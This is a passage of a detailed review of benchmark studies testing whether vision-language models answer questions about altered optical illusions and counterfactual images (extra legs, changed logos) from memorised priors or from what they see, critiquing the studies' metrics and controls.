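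For size illusions, the inducers lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the altered images by only 6 points, from 78.10 to 72.31 per cent, but lowered it on the originals by 64 points, from 90.91 to 26.45 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the altered images would conclude that the inducers barely affected the model.

This also complicates Sun and colleagues' comparison of developers. They subtract accuracy on altered illusions from accuracy on altered controls and find an average gap of 28.2 points for OpenAI's models, 16.5 for Google's, 15.5 for Anthropic's and 6.9 for Qwen. This calculation leaves out the originals, so a model that favours "different" will have a small gap even if the inducers make it misjudge equal figures.

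### Single illusions

Averages over 27 illusions could hide models that respond to the alteration in some figures and not in others. Sun and colleagues publish separate results for the Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer figures, each based on about 11 originals and ten times as many altered images. These are the accuracies for the Ebbinghaus figure:

| Model | Equal circles, rings | Unequal circles, rings | Equal circles, no rings | Unequal circles, no rings |
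|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 96% | 64% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 91% | 100% | 28% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 recognised most of the unequal circles in images without rings, but none in images with rings. Their scores are almost identical, although Sun and colleagues diagnose them differently. For this figure, memory seems to override vision in Opus 4.1 just as it does in GPT-5, so the competition between memory and vision in Opus 4.1's average score must come from other illusions.

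Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B did the opposite, answering "different" for nearly every picture with rings. This gave them some of the highest scores on the altered images, even though one of them recognised only 28 per cent of the unequal circles without rings. A person taken in by the original illusion would also answer "different". Whether the rings affect a model's comparison of the circles in a similar way is a separate question, which Watanabe's experiments address more directly.

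Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest Qwen model in the test, was a clear exception on the Müller-Lyer illusion. It got 100 per cent of the originals and 99 per cent of the altered figures right, so it must have responded to the lengths of the lines. Strangely, it recognised only 32 per cent of the unequal lines without arrowheads. It scored 0 on the altered Ebbinghaus figure. Its overall sum of 93.8 therefore doesn't show that it judged one illusion almost perfectly, and a model's sum doesn't necessarily describe its behaviour on every figure.

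Sun and colleagues also showed the models the inducers alone, either arrowheads without lines or rings without central circles, and asked the same question as before. A model cannot misjudge the length of lines that are not there. GPT-5 answered every time as if the missing lines or circles were equal. Opus 4.1 did so for 64 per cent of the pictures without lines and for none of those without circles.

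This is good evidence of recall in GPT-5, which could usually tell unequal circles from equal ones when no rings were present. It is weaker evidence in a model that calls everything equal. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also described the missing lines as equal every time, but it had recognised only 6 per cent of the unequal lines as unequal when there were no arrowheads. Its "equal" may be a default answer unrelated to the famous figure.

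The inducers could also cause errors simply by adding clutter. A ring of circles gives the model more shapes to sort out, and a model that loses track of the central ones may answer "same" by default. VI-Probe has no pictures with equally complicated but unfamiliar surroundings, which would test this directly. GPT-5's answers about missing circles are evidence against clutter as the whole explanation for its errors. So is its much better performance on altered size illusions when told to disregard prior knowledge, although its accuracy on the originals collapsed under the same instruction.

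### Later models

A later competition used images based on VI-Probe and asked one yes-or-no question about each. With only one question, a model cannot contradict itself about an image, so if it ignored the alteration, its accuracies on the original and altered images would add up to exactly 100 percent. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) tested models from Google's Gemini Flash family, mainly Gemini 3 Flash. Without extra tools, the models were almost perfect on the originals and well below chance on the altered images.

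A model that could not see the difference and had no preference would be right about half the time. These models scored below chance because they preferred the answer that fits the original illusion. Wang and Wang attribute this preference to altered illusions being rare in training data. Without controls, the result does not establish how much of the preference depends on recognising the figure.

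Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have done somewhat better. Zha and colleagues report that it scored 62.75 per cent without any aids on a sample of 63 competition images. If this score is the average of the accuracies on original and altered images, as in the competition's official scoring, the two add up to 125.5, which is more than 100, so the model must have responded to some of the alterations. Because the sample is so small, the score is about two standard errors above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

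### Changing the alteration in steps

Making the alteration larger should also help distinguish recall from weak vision. A model with weak vision should miss a slight difference between the circles but notice a large one. If the model is relying entirely on a remembered answer, it should give that answer however large the difference is.

Sun and colleagues plotted accuracy against the strength of the alteration, denoted α. On altered illusions, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 0 and 5 per cent at all ten strengths, while Opus 4.1's rose from 22 to 40 per cent. That rise is the main evidence that vision has some influence on Opus 4.1's answers. The control results are harder to understand, because two circles should become easier to tell apart as the difference between them grows. Instead, as the alteration grew stronger, accuracy fell from about 70 to 25 per cent for GPT-5 and from about 70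 to 20 per cent for Opus 4.1.

Sun and colleagues do not explain the fall, and they never define α in numbers. In *VI Probe*, the strengths for the Müller-Lyer figure run from 0.50 to 1.50 in steps of 0.10, omitting 1.00. These look like ratios of the two lines' lengths. If so, the alteration is smallest at 0.90 and 1.10 and largest at 0.50 and 1.50. Accuracy should then dip in the middle of the range and recover, which does not match a steady fall either. The data set's description calls the values "perturbation strength" and does not connect them with α.

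Other details of the curves are inconsistent. Sun and colleagues report a constant gap of about 62 points between GPT-5's two curves, but the gap cannot exceed 25 points where accuracy on the controls falls to 25 per cent. They also describe OpenAI's larger models as scoring 45 to 55 per cent on altered illusions at α = ±0.5. GPT-5 averaged 4.45 per cent over the ten strengths, and two scores of 45 per cent alone would have brought that average to 9. The average supports the flat curve, so the conclusion about GPT-5 holds whichever end of the scale stands for the larger difference. The rise in Opus 4.1's curve is much harder to interpret without knowing which end does.

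Sun and colleagues also collected human judgements on some of the images and identified the strength of change that people noticed about 95 per cent of the time. They report that most models already failed on the altered illusions below this threshold, at strengths where they still did reasonably well on the controls, and that many kept giving the prior answer far above it. They conclude that the models fail because they retrieve a remembered answer, not because the difference is too small to detect.

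The comparison at equal strengths with and without inducers is a sound basis for this, at least for GPT-5. The human threshold adds less than it seems to, because its position on the scale has no clear meaning unless α has one. A small alteration can also cancel the illusion. If the line that looks shorter in the Müller-Lyer figure is made slightly longer, the two unequal lines can look equal to a person. An answer of "same" would then match human perception, and only alterations well above the threshold rule this out.

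At α = 1.0, GPT-5 had the second-best accuracy of the 15 models on the controls but the worst on the illusions, while Haiku 4.5 ranked ninth on the controls and in the top three on the illusions. Sun and colleagues infer that handling plain alterations and resisting illusions are separate skills. But the illusion ranking uses only altered images, for which "different" is always the right answer, so a model can reach the top by answering "different" more often than the others.

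## Recognising the figure and responding to its effect

In VI-Probe, Claude Haiku 4.5 said the two equal circles of the Ebbinghaus figure were different sizes. If the surrounding rings affected how it compared the circles, its answer should change when the rings change. If it only recognised the figure, it should give the same answer for any picture that looks enough like the original. Watanabe, at Japan's National Institute for Basic Biology, designed a large experiment to distinguish these two explanations and ran it in October 2026 on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

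### Three versions of 25 figures

A program drew new pictures of 25 classical illusions in varied colours, sizes and positions, so these exact images could not have been in the models' training data. The set includes the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and checker shadow illusions, as well as still patterns that seem to move. Watanabe left out ambiguous drawings and impossible objects because they have no single correct answer.

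Each figure comes in three versions. The normal version shows the illusion. The reversed version swaps the inducers, such as the two kinds of arrowhead in the Müller-Lyer figure, so that the line that looked shorter to people now looks longer. The third version is a control that should not produce the illusion. Each version has four drawings, which makes 300 images in total. For 11 of the illusions, two of the four control drawings contain a real difference of 10 per cent, such as one longer line, to check that a model can detect the property in question.

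For 13 of the figures, the model chooses between two sides or answers "same". For the other 12, it answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether it sees a triangle. Reversing a yes-or-no figure gives another form of the illusion with the same expected answer. In the Hering figure, for example, straight lines look bowed against a fan of rays, and in the reversed form they look bowed in the other direction.

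Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels of instruction:

| Level | Prompt for a Müller-Lyer figure |
|---|---|
| −1, false fact | States that the line that looks shorter to people is slightly longer, then asks which looks longer |
| 0, neutral | "Which line looks longer?" |
| 1, warning | Warns the model not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2, physical fact | "Which line is actually longer?" |
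| 3, illusion | States that the picture is an illusion |
| 4, kind | States that it is an illusion of length |
| 5, name | Gives the name of the illusion |
| 6, truth | "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" |

Every question except level 2 is about how the picture looks. Each prompt had three wordings, and Watanabe sent each wording 16 times because a model's answers are partly random. That makes 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 one-word answers. Watanabe ran the whole series twice on both models, once with thinking (reasoning in text before the answer) turned off and once with it optional, giving 460,800 answers. When thinking was optional, Haiku used it in 99 per cent of calls and Sonnet in 31 per cent.

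### Cancelling out habits

The share of illusion answers is a poor measure by itself. The question "Even so, which line looks longer?" prompts the model to pick a line, and a model that always picked the top one would give the illusion answer whenever the top line looks longer to people.

For the 13 two-sided figures, Watanabe therefore ignores the answer "same" and pools the rest over normal and reversed images:

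D = n(illusion side) ÷ [n(illusion side) + n(other side)]

Suppose a model answers questions about 100 normal Müller-Lyer images, in which the top line looks longer, and 100 reversed ones, in which the bottom line does. If it always answers "top", it names the illusion side 100 times in 200, and D is 0.5. If it always follows the arrowheads, D is 1. If it does some of both, answering "top" for 95 of the normal images and 60 of the reversed ones, it names the illusion side 95 + 40 = 135 times, and D is 0.675. The preference for "top" cancels out, so the excess over 0.5 comes from the arrowheads.

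This does not work for the yes-or-no figures, because their normal and reversed versions have the same expected answer. For these, Watanabe subtracts the answers to the controls and calls the result the stimulus effect:

Δ = p(illusion answer, normal and reversed) − p(illusion answer, control)

A model that answers "yes, it moves" to every picture scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that answers "yes" to 90 per cent of the illusions and 30 per cent of the controls scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

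### Answers that follow the inducers

| Model | Illusion answers, physical fact | Illusion answers, after the truth | D, neutral question | D, after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The two D values for Sonnet without thinking are averages of the results that Watanabe gives for single illusions.

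Telling the models that the picture was an illusion, what kind it was or what it was called did not reduce illusion answers. Even when the prompt stated that the lines were equal, Sonnet with thinking named the illusion side in 85 per cent of the answers that named a side (95 per cent confidence interval 74 to 96). When the question was about appearance, only the warning reduced illusion answers.

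Sonnet's D averaged 0.85 but differed sharply between figures. For eight of the 13, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and checker shadow, it was between 0.98 and 1.00. For the Ponzo, Jastrow and vertical-horizontal illusions it was between 0.46 and 0.50, so the answers did not follow the inducers at all. The model may have always named the side that looks longer in the usual drawing and ignored the reversal. The Ponzo effect may also be weak in some drawings, as Shinozaki and colleagues found when few of their participants saw it. For the vertical-horizontal figure, Watanabe is unsure which way the reversed version should look to people.

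Over the 12 yes-or-no figures, the stimulus effect was smaller, averaging 0.33 for Sonnet with thinking after the truth, although it was high for some, such as the Hering figure at 0.89. But the subtraction removes the influence of recognition only if the control still resembles the famous figure. A model that recognised the Hering figure by its rays could report curved lines when the rays were present and straight lines when they were absent. It would then score 1 even if the rays had no effect on how it processed the lines.

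D has a similar weakness, since it cancels a preference for one side but not knowledge of a rule. A model may have learned that the circle among small circles looks bigger. When the rings change places, it can find the small circles, apply the rule again and get a D of 1. Watanabe accepts that the data cannot rule out the possibility that the models have simply learned how people describe such figures.

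The results for Haiku fit either explanation. Its side answers followed the inducers only when it could reason in text first, as one would expect if it identified the figure and then applied a rule. But reasoning may also have helped it to use the picture in general, because in plain comparisons it detected the real 10 per cent differences in 100 per cent of calls with thinking and only 77 per cent without.

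The false statements at level −1 always named the side opposite the illusion, yet D stayed between 0.81 and 0.87. This means little for Haiku without thinking. On control images, where the stated side was random, it named the opposite side in 69 per cent of its side answers, apparently because it read "even so" as a contrast. Sonnet named the stated side in 84 per cent of its side answers on the controls, but went against the statement when the inducers were present. The illusion images therefore led Sonnet to reject a kind of statement it otherwise mostly accepted, but either a remembered rule or a perceptual effect could explain this.

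### An illusion that the models could not name

An illusion missing from the training data would be a better test, because a model cannot repeat an explanation it was never trained on. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, used a figure that nearly meets this condition. A short slanted line lies inside a circle at the lower left, and 11 dots run down the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. The 131 participants placed the hit much lower, at dot 4.65 from the top on average, and only six chose the correct dot. Four models were asked to name the figure, 80 times in total, and never did.

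Five models also placed the hit too low, and only 2 of their 299 answers named the top dot. Watanabe and colleagues scored the error from 0 for the top dot to 10 for the bottom one, averaging across two questions, one that counts from the top and one that counts from the bottom. People scored 4.15, the two Qwen2.5-VL models 4.91 and 4.95, Claude Sonnet 4.6 5.17, Gemini 3.5 Flash 6.04 and GPT-5.5 Instant 7.78. The group suggests that the models have absorbed a general human bias from the way people describe pictures, rather than memorised this figure.

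The results may also have a more mundane explanation. The correct dot is the top one, so every wrong answer is too low, and the models' errors had to be in the same direction as people's. A model that ignored the line and always chose the middle dot would score exactly 5, and three of the five models scored close to that. The larger Qwen model answered about 5.2 on average when counting from the top and about 5.4 when counting from the bottom. If these numbers referred to the same dot, they would add up to 12, so the model was choosing different dots, which a habit of answering "five" would explain. People's answers also fell slightly short of 12, adding up to 11.01. Guessing the middle cannot explain the result for GPT-5.5 Instant, but that model was also much further from the human average than the others.

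Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with the correct dot in the middle of the column, where errors could go in either direction. Until someone does this, the figure offers only weak evidence that models respond to an illusion they have not learned about.

### Answers that follow the figure

For four of the yes-or-no figures in the larger experiment, recognition is the better explanation, because the models gave the illusion answer to controls that should produce no illusion:

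- The Fraser spiral consists of separate circles that look like a spiral because of their twisted pattern. The control has no twist, but the models still called it a spiral.
- The Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern seem to move. In the controls, Watanabe removed the contrasts of brightness or direction that cause this, and the models still reported movement or shimmering.
- The Kanizsa triangle consists of three discs with wedges cut out of them. The control turns the wedges outwards, and the models still reported a triangle.

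They did this in 90 to 100 per cent of calls for the Kanizsa control and in 94 to 100 per cent for the other three. In a check before the main run, the models named the illusion and its "typical" answer in their summarised reasoning before giving that answer, which is direct evidence of recall.

These controls are similar to altered illusions, and the models made the same error that Ullman had found in earlier models. Unlike Ullman, Watanabe asked how the pictures looked. No people took part, so the controls are only assumed to look still, or free of triangles, to people. Three discs at the corners of a triangle might lead some people to answer "yes" as well.

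For the Kanizsa images, Sonnet's answers to the neutral question reported a triangle less often for the real illusion than for the control, by 37 percentage points without thinking and 45 with it. The illusory edges therefore did not make "triangle" a more likely answer. Perhaps Sonnet answered "no" because it had learned that the triangle in the original is not really there.

A stimulus effect of zero does not always indicate recognition. The effect was also close to zero at the neutral question for the scintillating grid, in which people see dark spots flashing at the crossings, but the models hardly ever reported that illusion in either the original or the control. For the Fraser spiral, they reported the illusion almost every time in both. If a model gives the illusion answer to every control, the measure cannot register any further effect of the inducers.

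### The rotating snakes

In the rotating snakes illusion, rings made of repeating light and dark segments seem to turn, in a direction set by the order of brightness within the segments. The possible answers to Watanabe's question are clockwise, anticlockwise and "still". The control image alternates the order, so people see no motion. The models still answered that it was rotating in 92 to 100 per cent of calls, which looks like recognition of the figure rather than a response to its effect.

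Haiku named the same direction whichever way the segments ran, so its D was between 0.50 and 0.53. Sonnet with thinking named the direction that people would see, with a D of 0.99 on the neutral question. It must have got the order of the segments from the picture, because the overall shape is the same in both versions.

Both routes can therefore contribute to one answer. Recognition may lead a model to say "it rotates", while the details of the picture determine which direction it reports. Sonnet may have known the published rule that links the order of brightness to the direction of rotation. Without thinking, its D was only 0.61 on the neutral question, which suggests that reasoning helped it apply such a rule. But after it was told the truth, its D reached 0.94 even without thinking.

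### When the question is about the physical fact

When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, illusion answers fell to 13 per cent for Haiku without thinking and to 3 per cent or less in the other settings. Watanabe concludes from this, and from the models' success on the real 10 per cent differences, that the models can see the compared property and report it when asked.

The conclusion needs qualifying because the real differences appeared only in control images, which had no inducers. The abstract's phrase "in the same displays" could suggest that the models detected a longer line with its arrowheads still attached, but they were never asked to do this. The published success rates on these differences also come from the neutral question about appearance, not the question about physical fact.

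In the normal and reversed images, the two lines or circles are always equal, because reversing an image swaps the inducers without changing the compared property. "Same" is therefore always the correct answer to the physical question. It is also the prior answer, so a model could answer correctly from recall alone. GPT-5's success on the original illusions in VI-Probe was misleading for the same reason.

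To repeat Ullman's test for size, length or brightness, Watanabe would have needed images with both the inducers and a real difference, but the set has none. The 460,800 answers therefore don't show whether Sonnet 5.5 would notice that one Müller-Lyer line is 10 per cent longer despite the arrowheads or answer "same".

### The newest models

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of altered illusions on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The most recent models with such results are apparently Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and, from OpenAI, the GPT-5 family. For models released in the second half of 2026, the closest evidence comes from Watanabe's controls and broader tests of vision.

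The broadest evaluation, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and four other systems on 55 benchmarks. One is the benchmark by Vo and colleagues, whose counterfactual images include optical illusions. However, the paper reports only combined scores for each ability. It lists this benchmark next to two tests of counting, so the results probably count towards the visual counting score, which was 82.7 for Astra, 69.6 for Fable 5 and 94.0 for people. A model could get any of these scores while failing on every altered illusion.

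Astra also scored 96.0 on spatial reasoning about flat images, slightly above the human score of 95.8, so such a model is less likely to miss a plain difference between two circles. It might still miss the difference if the circles had rings around them. In VI-Probe, the rings made GPT-5 miss differences that it could otherwise detect.

Slightly older models show the same gap. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3 per cent on the benchmark by Vo and colleagues and 81.6 per cent on the edited images of *HallusionBench*. The second score is encouraging, but only some of the edited images are altered illusions, and the others may account for most of the correct answers.

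In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) avoided the famous drawings because models may have memorised the answers. They collected 650 unedited images of real scenes that mislead people, for example through shadows, reflections or one object hiding another, and wrote more than 3,000 questions about them. With thinking modes mostly off, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.39 per cent correctly and GPT-5.5 59.22 per cent. Current models therefore have trouble with misleading scenes even when they have no famous figure to recall, but misreading an unfamiliar photograph is a different error from reporting an illusion that someone has removed.

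## Familiar subjects with one feature changed

Counting questions make it easier to tell recall from weak vision than questions about illusions do. A model with weak vision could miscount the legs of a five-legged dog as three, four or six, but one that relies on recall will answer four, the usual number for a dog. Vo and colleagues built their benchmark, VLMBias, mostly from such questions.

### How VLMBias works

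VLMBias has seven domains, ranging from very well-known subjects to a pattern that Vo and colleagues invented. For the animals, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 familiar ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each from the side and then made four attempts to add a leg. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept pictures of 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They made the altered logos with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which sometimes drew the familiar version anyway. For example, when the researchers asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew four. Computer programs drew the images in the other five domains.

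The set has 464 pictures, each in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images. Vo and colleagues call all of them counterfactual, but 66 of the pictures are unaltered illusions, which leaves 398 altered ones. Size had little effect on accuracy, which averaged 15.43 per cent for the smallest images and 18.28 per cent for the largest.

The models answered two counting questions about each image, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." The questions do not name the subject or suggest a number. Those about a Nike shoe, for example, refer to "stylized curves". For the illusions, the models answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether two circles are equal in size. Vo and colleagues calculated both accuracy and a bias rate, the share of answers that match the prior answer.

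The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They first checked that the models could recognise the subjects by showing them 66 unaltered images, and all five scored 100 per cent. For the illusions, however, the models only had to give the figure's name, the question that usually goes with it and the accepted answer. This tested their recall of facts about the illusions, not how well they judged the pictures.

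| Domain | Images | Alteration | Correct | Prior answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | one extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos on shoes and cars | 207 | a changed number of stripes, rings or similar parts | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| National flags | 120 | one star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 144 | one piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | 84 | one row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
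| Optical illusions | 396 | correct answer reversed in half of them | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 168 | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average of the seven | | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The score for illusions is much higher than the others only because it includes the originals. The models judged 78.02 per cent of the original illusions correctly, but only 23.74 per cent of the altered ones. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, with 92.17 per cent on the originals and 5.05 per cent on the altered ones. As in VI-Probe, if a model ignores the alteration, its two accuracies should add up to about 100. The sums for these five models range from 97 to 109. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 65.91 per cent of the altered illusions right but only 42.68 per cent of the originals. Like Claude Haiku 4.5 in VI-Probe, it seems to have favoured the other answer more than it responded to the change.

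The published bias rate for illusions also counts errors on the original illusions as biased answers. Excluding the originals would lower overall accuracy from 17.05 to about 13 per cent and raise the overall share of prior answers from 75.70 to about 80 per cent.

### Do the models simply count badly?

A model that knows dogs have four legs can answer correctly without counting them, so the perfect score on unaltered images does not show that the models can count. On the altered images, in the five domains with familiar subjects to count, between 92 and 99 per cent of the wrong answers were the ones expected from prior knowledge. Random miscounting would have produced a wider spread of answers.

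But nearly all the alterations change the count by one. A model that overlooks one of a dog's five legs will answer "four" whether or not it has learned that dogs have four legs, and legs are easy to overlook in a side view. Some results suggest that visibility matters. The models got 17.57 per cent of the shoe logos right but only 0.44 per cent of the car logos, a difference Vo and colleagues attribute to the small size of an emblem on a whole car. The models were also better at counting the stars on flags, which are separate, than the stripes, which touch each other.

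*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) deals with most of this problem. Its test has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, covering 379 subjects that include animals, buildings, food and flags. Most of the counts are small, but many of the changes are large, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The model chooses from four numbers, which always include the correct count and the usual one.

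Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on ordinary pictures to 49.5 per cent on altered ones. The models gave the usual count for 39.1 per cent of the altered pictures and one of the other two wrong numbers for 11.4 per cent. The usual count made up 77 per cent of the errors, compared with 33 per cent expected if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random.

The difference between adding and removing parts is even better evidence that the models answer from knowledge of the subject. When Alzahrani and colleagues added parts, the models gave the usual count in 22 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on how many were added. When they removed parts, the share rose to between 64 and 67 per cent. A tendency to overlook legs would lead a model to answer "two" for a three-legged dog, so it doesn't explain the answer "four", which includes a leg that isn't there. The model may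 be assuming that the missing leg is hidden, but that assumption would also come from knowledge of dogs.

Poor counting does contribute to the errors. On the altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69 per cent when there were two parts to count to 20 per cent when there were seven or more. Accuracy did not fall in this way on the ordinary pictures, presumably because recalling that a spider has eight legs is no harder than recalling that a bird has two. The two explanations can also apply together, since a model that cannot count reliably may give the usual number instead. This may have happened with VLMBias's altered Go boards, which have about 19 lines in each direction. None of the five models counted the lines correctly on any of these boards.

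Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for every original image and for 25.11 per cent of the altered ones. Poor counting could still explain the errors, because a model has to count the legs to answer, and one that missed the fifth leg in the altered image would answer "yes" both times. A model that tends to agree with any question would do the same, which is why Alzahrani and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of their test.

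A side-by-side comparison has the same weakness. Vo and colleagues showed the models an original animal next to its altered version and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" in only 11.76 per cent of cases. They did not use the difference, possibly because they did not detect it, because they treated two pictures of one animal as necessarily matching, or because they tended to answer "yes". Vo and colleagues also probed a vision encoder and could usually recover the number of legs from its output, which is better evidence that the extra leg is visible to a model.

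### How well people do

Vo and colleagues report that people under time pressure score from about 45 to 96 per cent on the animal pictures in their benchmark. Each of 78 participants saw ten pictures, five of them altered, for a fixed time between 0.2 and 2 seconds, then chose an answer from a list.

| Viewing time | Correct, altered | Correct, all pictures | Usual number given for altered pictures |
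|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 71.67% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 84.38% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 90.36% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 96.88% | 5.00% |

The top of the reported range matches the score of 96.88 per cent for all pictures, including the unaltered animals, after two seconds. The best score on altered animals alone was 93.75 per cent. The 45 per cent figure matches none of the results. The lowest score was 50 per cent, or 45 correct answers out of 90, so someone may have mistaken the number of correct answers for a percentage.

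The models scored 2.12 per cent on the same altered animals with no time limit, although they had no list of answers to choose from. People also gave the usual number of legs for about a third of the altered animals when they saw them for only 0.2 seconds, but almost never did so when they had two seconds. The pictures are therefore clear enough for people to count the legs at a glance or slightly longer. Vo and colleagues have no human scores for the other six domains. Some of those tasks, such as counting the lines on a Go board, would take a person much longer.

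In *CounterCount*, the majority answer of 25 people per picture was correct for 98.9 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. Using the majority answer hides individual mistakes. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew that odd counts could occur. The scores confirm that the pictures are unambiguous, but one unprepared person would score lower.

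### Does recognising the subject cause the error?

If the models answer from knowledge because they recognise the subject, they should make the error less often when the subject is harder to recognise. An early trial by Vo and colleagues suggested this. Some models, including o4-mini, correctly counted four stripes on an altered Adidas logo against a white background. The researchers then put the logos on shoes and cars to make the task harder.

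They later removed the backgrounds from the images in all seven domains, using a segmentation tool to cut out the object in photographs and code for the drawn images. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14 per cent, and prior answers fell by 40.58 points to 35.12 per cent. Only about half of the lost prior answers became correct, and the rest became other wrong answers, which rose from about 7 to 27 per cent of the total. Without the background, the models relied less on the usual number, but they often still could not count.

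Vo and colleagues conclude that the background triggers the answer expected from prior knowledge. But removing the background also leaves less to look at and makes the relevant part easier to find, which would help a model with weak vision even if recognition played no role.

Alzahrani and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this experiment, in which they blurred the subject and its surroundings but kept the parts to be counted sharp and in place. Across the 16 models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points and prior answers fell by 4.8. This supports the idea that recognition contributes to the errors, but the effect is much smaller than in VLMBias. One reason may be that blurring does not fully prevent recognition, because a sharp leg or feather can still be enough to identify a bird. Another may be that some of the improvement in VLMBias came from making the object easier to see.

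The evidence on whether naming the subject affects accuracy is mixed. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above the picture, for example "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion", average accuracy fell from 17.05 to 12.56 per cent. Putting the name in the question instead lowered the average accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini by 4.75 points. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal" and found almost no change in accuracy or prior answers.

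The domain scores may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the loss from names in the question came from chess pieces, where accuracy fell by 17.53 points, and flags, where it fell by 6.67. Accuracy for animals did not change, but at 0.09 per cent it had almost no room to fall. A name may matter little when the picture already makes the subject obvious, as a photograph of a parrot does. Accuracy also fell by 2.83 points for the patterned grids, which are not a famous subject, so part of the loss may come simply from changing the wording.

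Vo and colleagues also argue that larger models are more biased because they have memorised more. Among the open models they compared, the prior answer made up 52.56 per cent of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 67.94 per cent from the 72-billion-parameter version. The shares were 58.96 per cent for the smaller of Mistral's two Pixtral models and 72.31 per cent for the larger. But the smaller Qwen model was less than three points more accurate than the larger one, and the smaller Pixtral model was slightly less accurate. The smaller models gave fewer prior answers mainly because they made more errors of other kinds.

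The pattern does not hold in newer models. In *CounterCount*, larger models in the same open family tended to be more accurate on altered pictures and to give the usual count less often, except in Gemma 3. So greater size does not reliably make the error worse, and the two pairs in VLMBias are too few to support a general rule.

The differences between kinds of subject in *CounterCount* fit the idea of recall better. The models got 82 per cent of the altered buildings right and gave the usual count for 9 per cent. For insects and other crawling creatures, they got 20 per cent right and gave the usual count for 73 per cent. Cottages vary in how many chimneys they have, but a spider almost always has eight legs. However, the legs of insects and spiders are also thinner and more numerous than chimneys, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how strongly a count is expected.

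### When the expectation comes from the picture itself

The patterned grids in VLMBias test whether a model also makes this error when it has no stored fact to recall. Each grid has 6 to 12 cells per side, and each cell contains dots or tally marks. Cells at the edge hold one mark, and the number rises towards the centre. One cell breaks the pattern, for example by having one tally mark too many, and the model has to count the marks in that cell.

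The models were right 22.44 per cent of the time, and 43.45 per cent of their answers matched the number that fits the pattern. These matching answers made up 56 per cent of their errors, compared with at least 92 per cent in the counting domains with familiar subjects. Vo and colleagues take this as a bias towards the pattern in the surrounding cells. If they are right, a model can form an expectation from a single picture, although this seems to influence it less than facts about dogs or logos do.

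A simpler explanation is that the models sometimes read the wrong cell. Many neighbouring cells contain the number that the pattern predicts for the odd one, so a model that read one of them by mistake would often give that number without inferring it from the pattern. Asking for the same count with the other cells left blank, and again with random numbers in them, would help distinguish the two explanations.

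### How the question is worded

Three earlier benchmarks, PhD, VLind-Bench and ViLP, also contain pictures that contradict common knowledge. Vo and colleagues object that the wording of these benchmarks' questions often introduces the expectation. PhD uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" about a picture in which the cat is smaller. VLind-Bench also uses yes-or-no questions, but adds checks of the model's knowledge of the relevant fact and its perception of the picture. Most ViLP questions require the model to identify something, and one version puts a misleading fact before the question. A wrong answer to such questions may come from the text rather than from recognising anything in the picture.

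Suggestive wording does not automatically make a test harder, though. The best scores Vo and colleagues list for the three benchmarks are 81.2, 89.4 and 70.0 per cent, far above any model's score on VLMBias. VLMBias must therefore be difficult mainly for other reasons, such as the need for an exact count and the small size of the changes.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), Sun, Tu and colleagues, a different group from the makers of VI-Probe, deliberately stated the usual fact about the subject before asking about the picture. GPT-5 was right about 78.3 per cent of the original images but only 46.7 per cent of the altered ones, averaged over five domains that include counting, fashion logos and medical scans. Both the prompt and the model's own knowledge contradict the altered pictures, so the lower score is not a good estimate of how the model would answer a neutral question.

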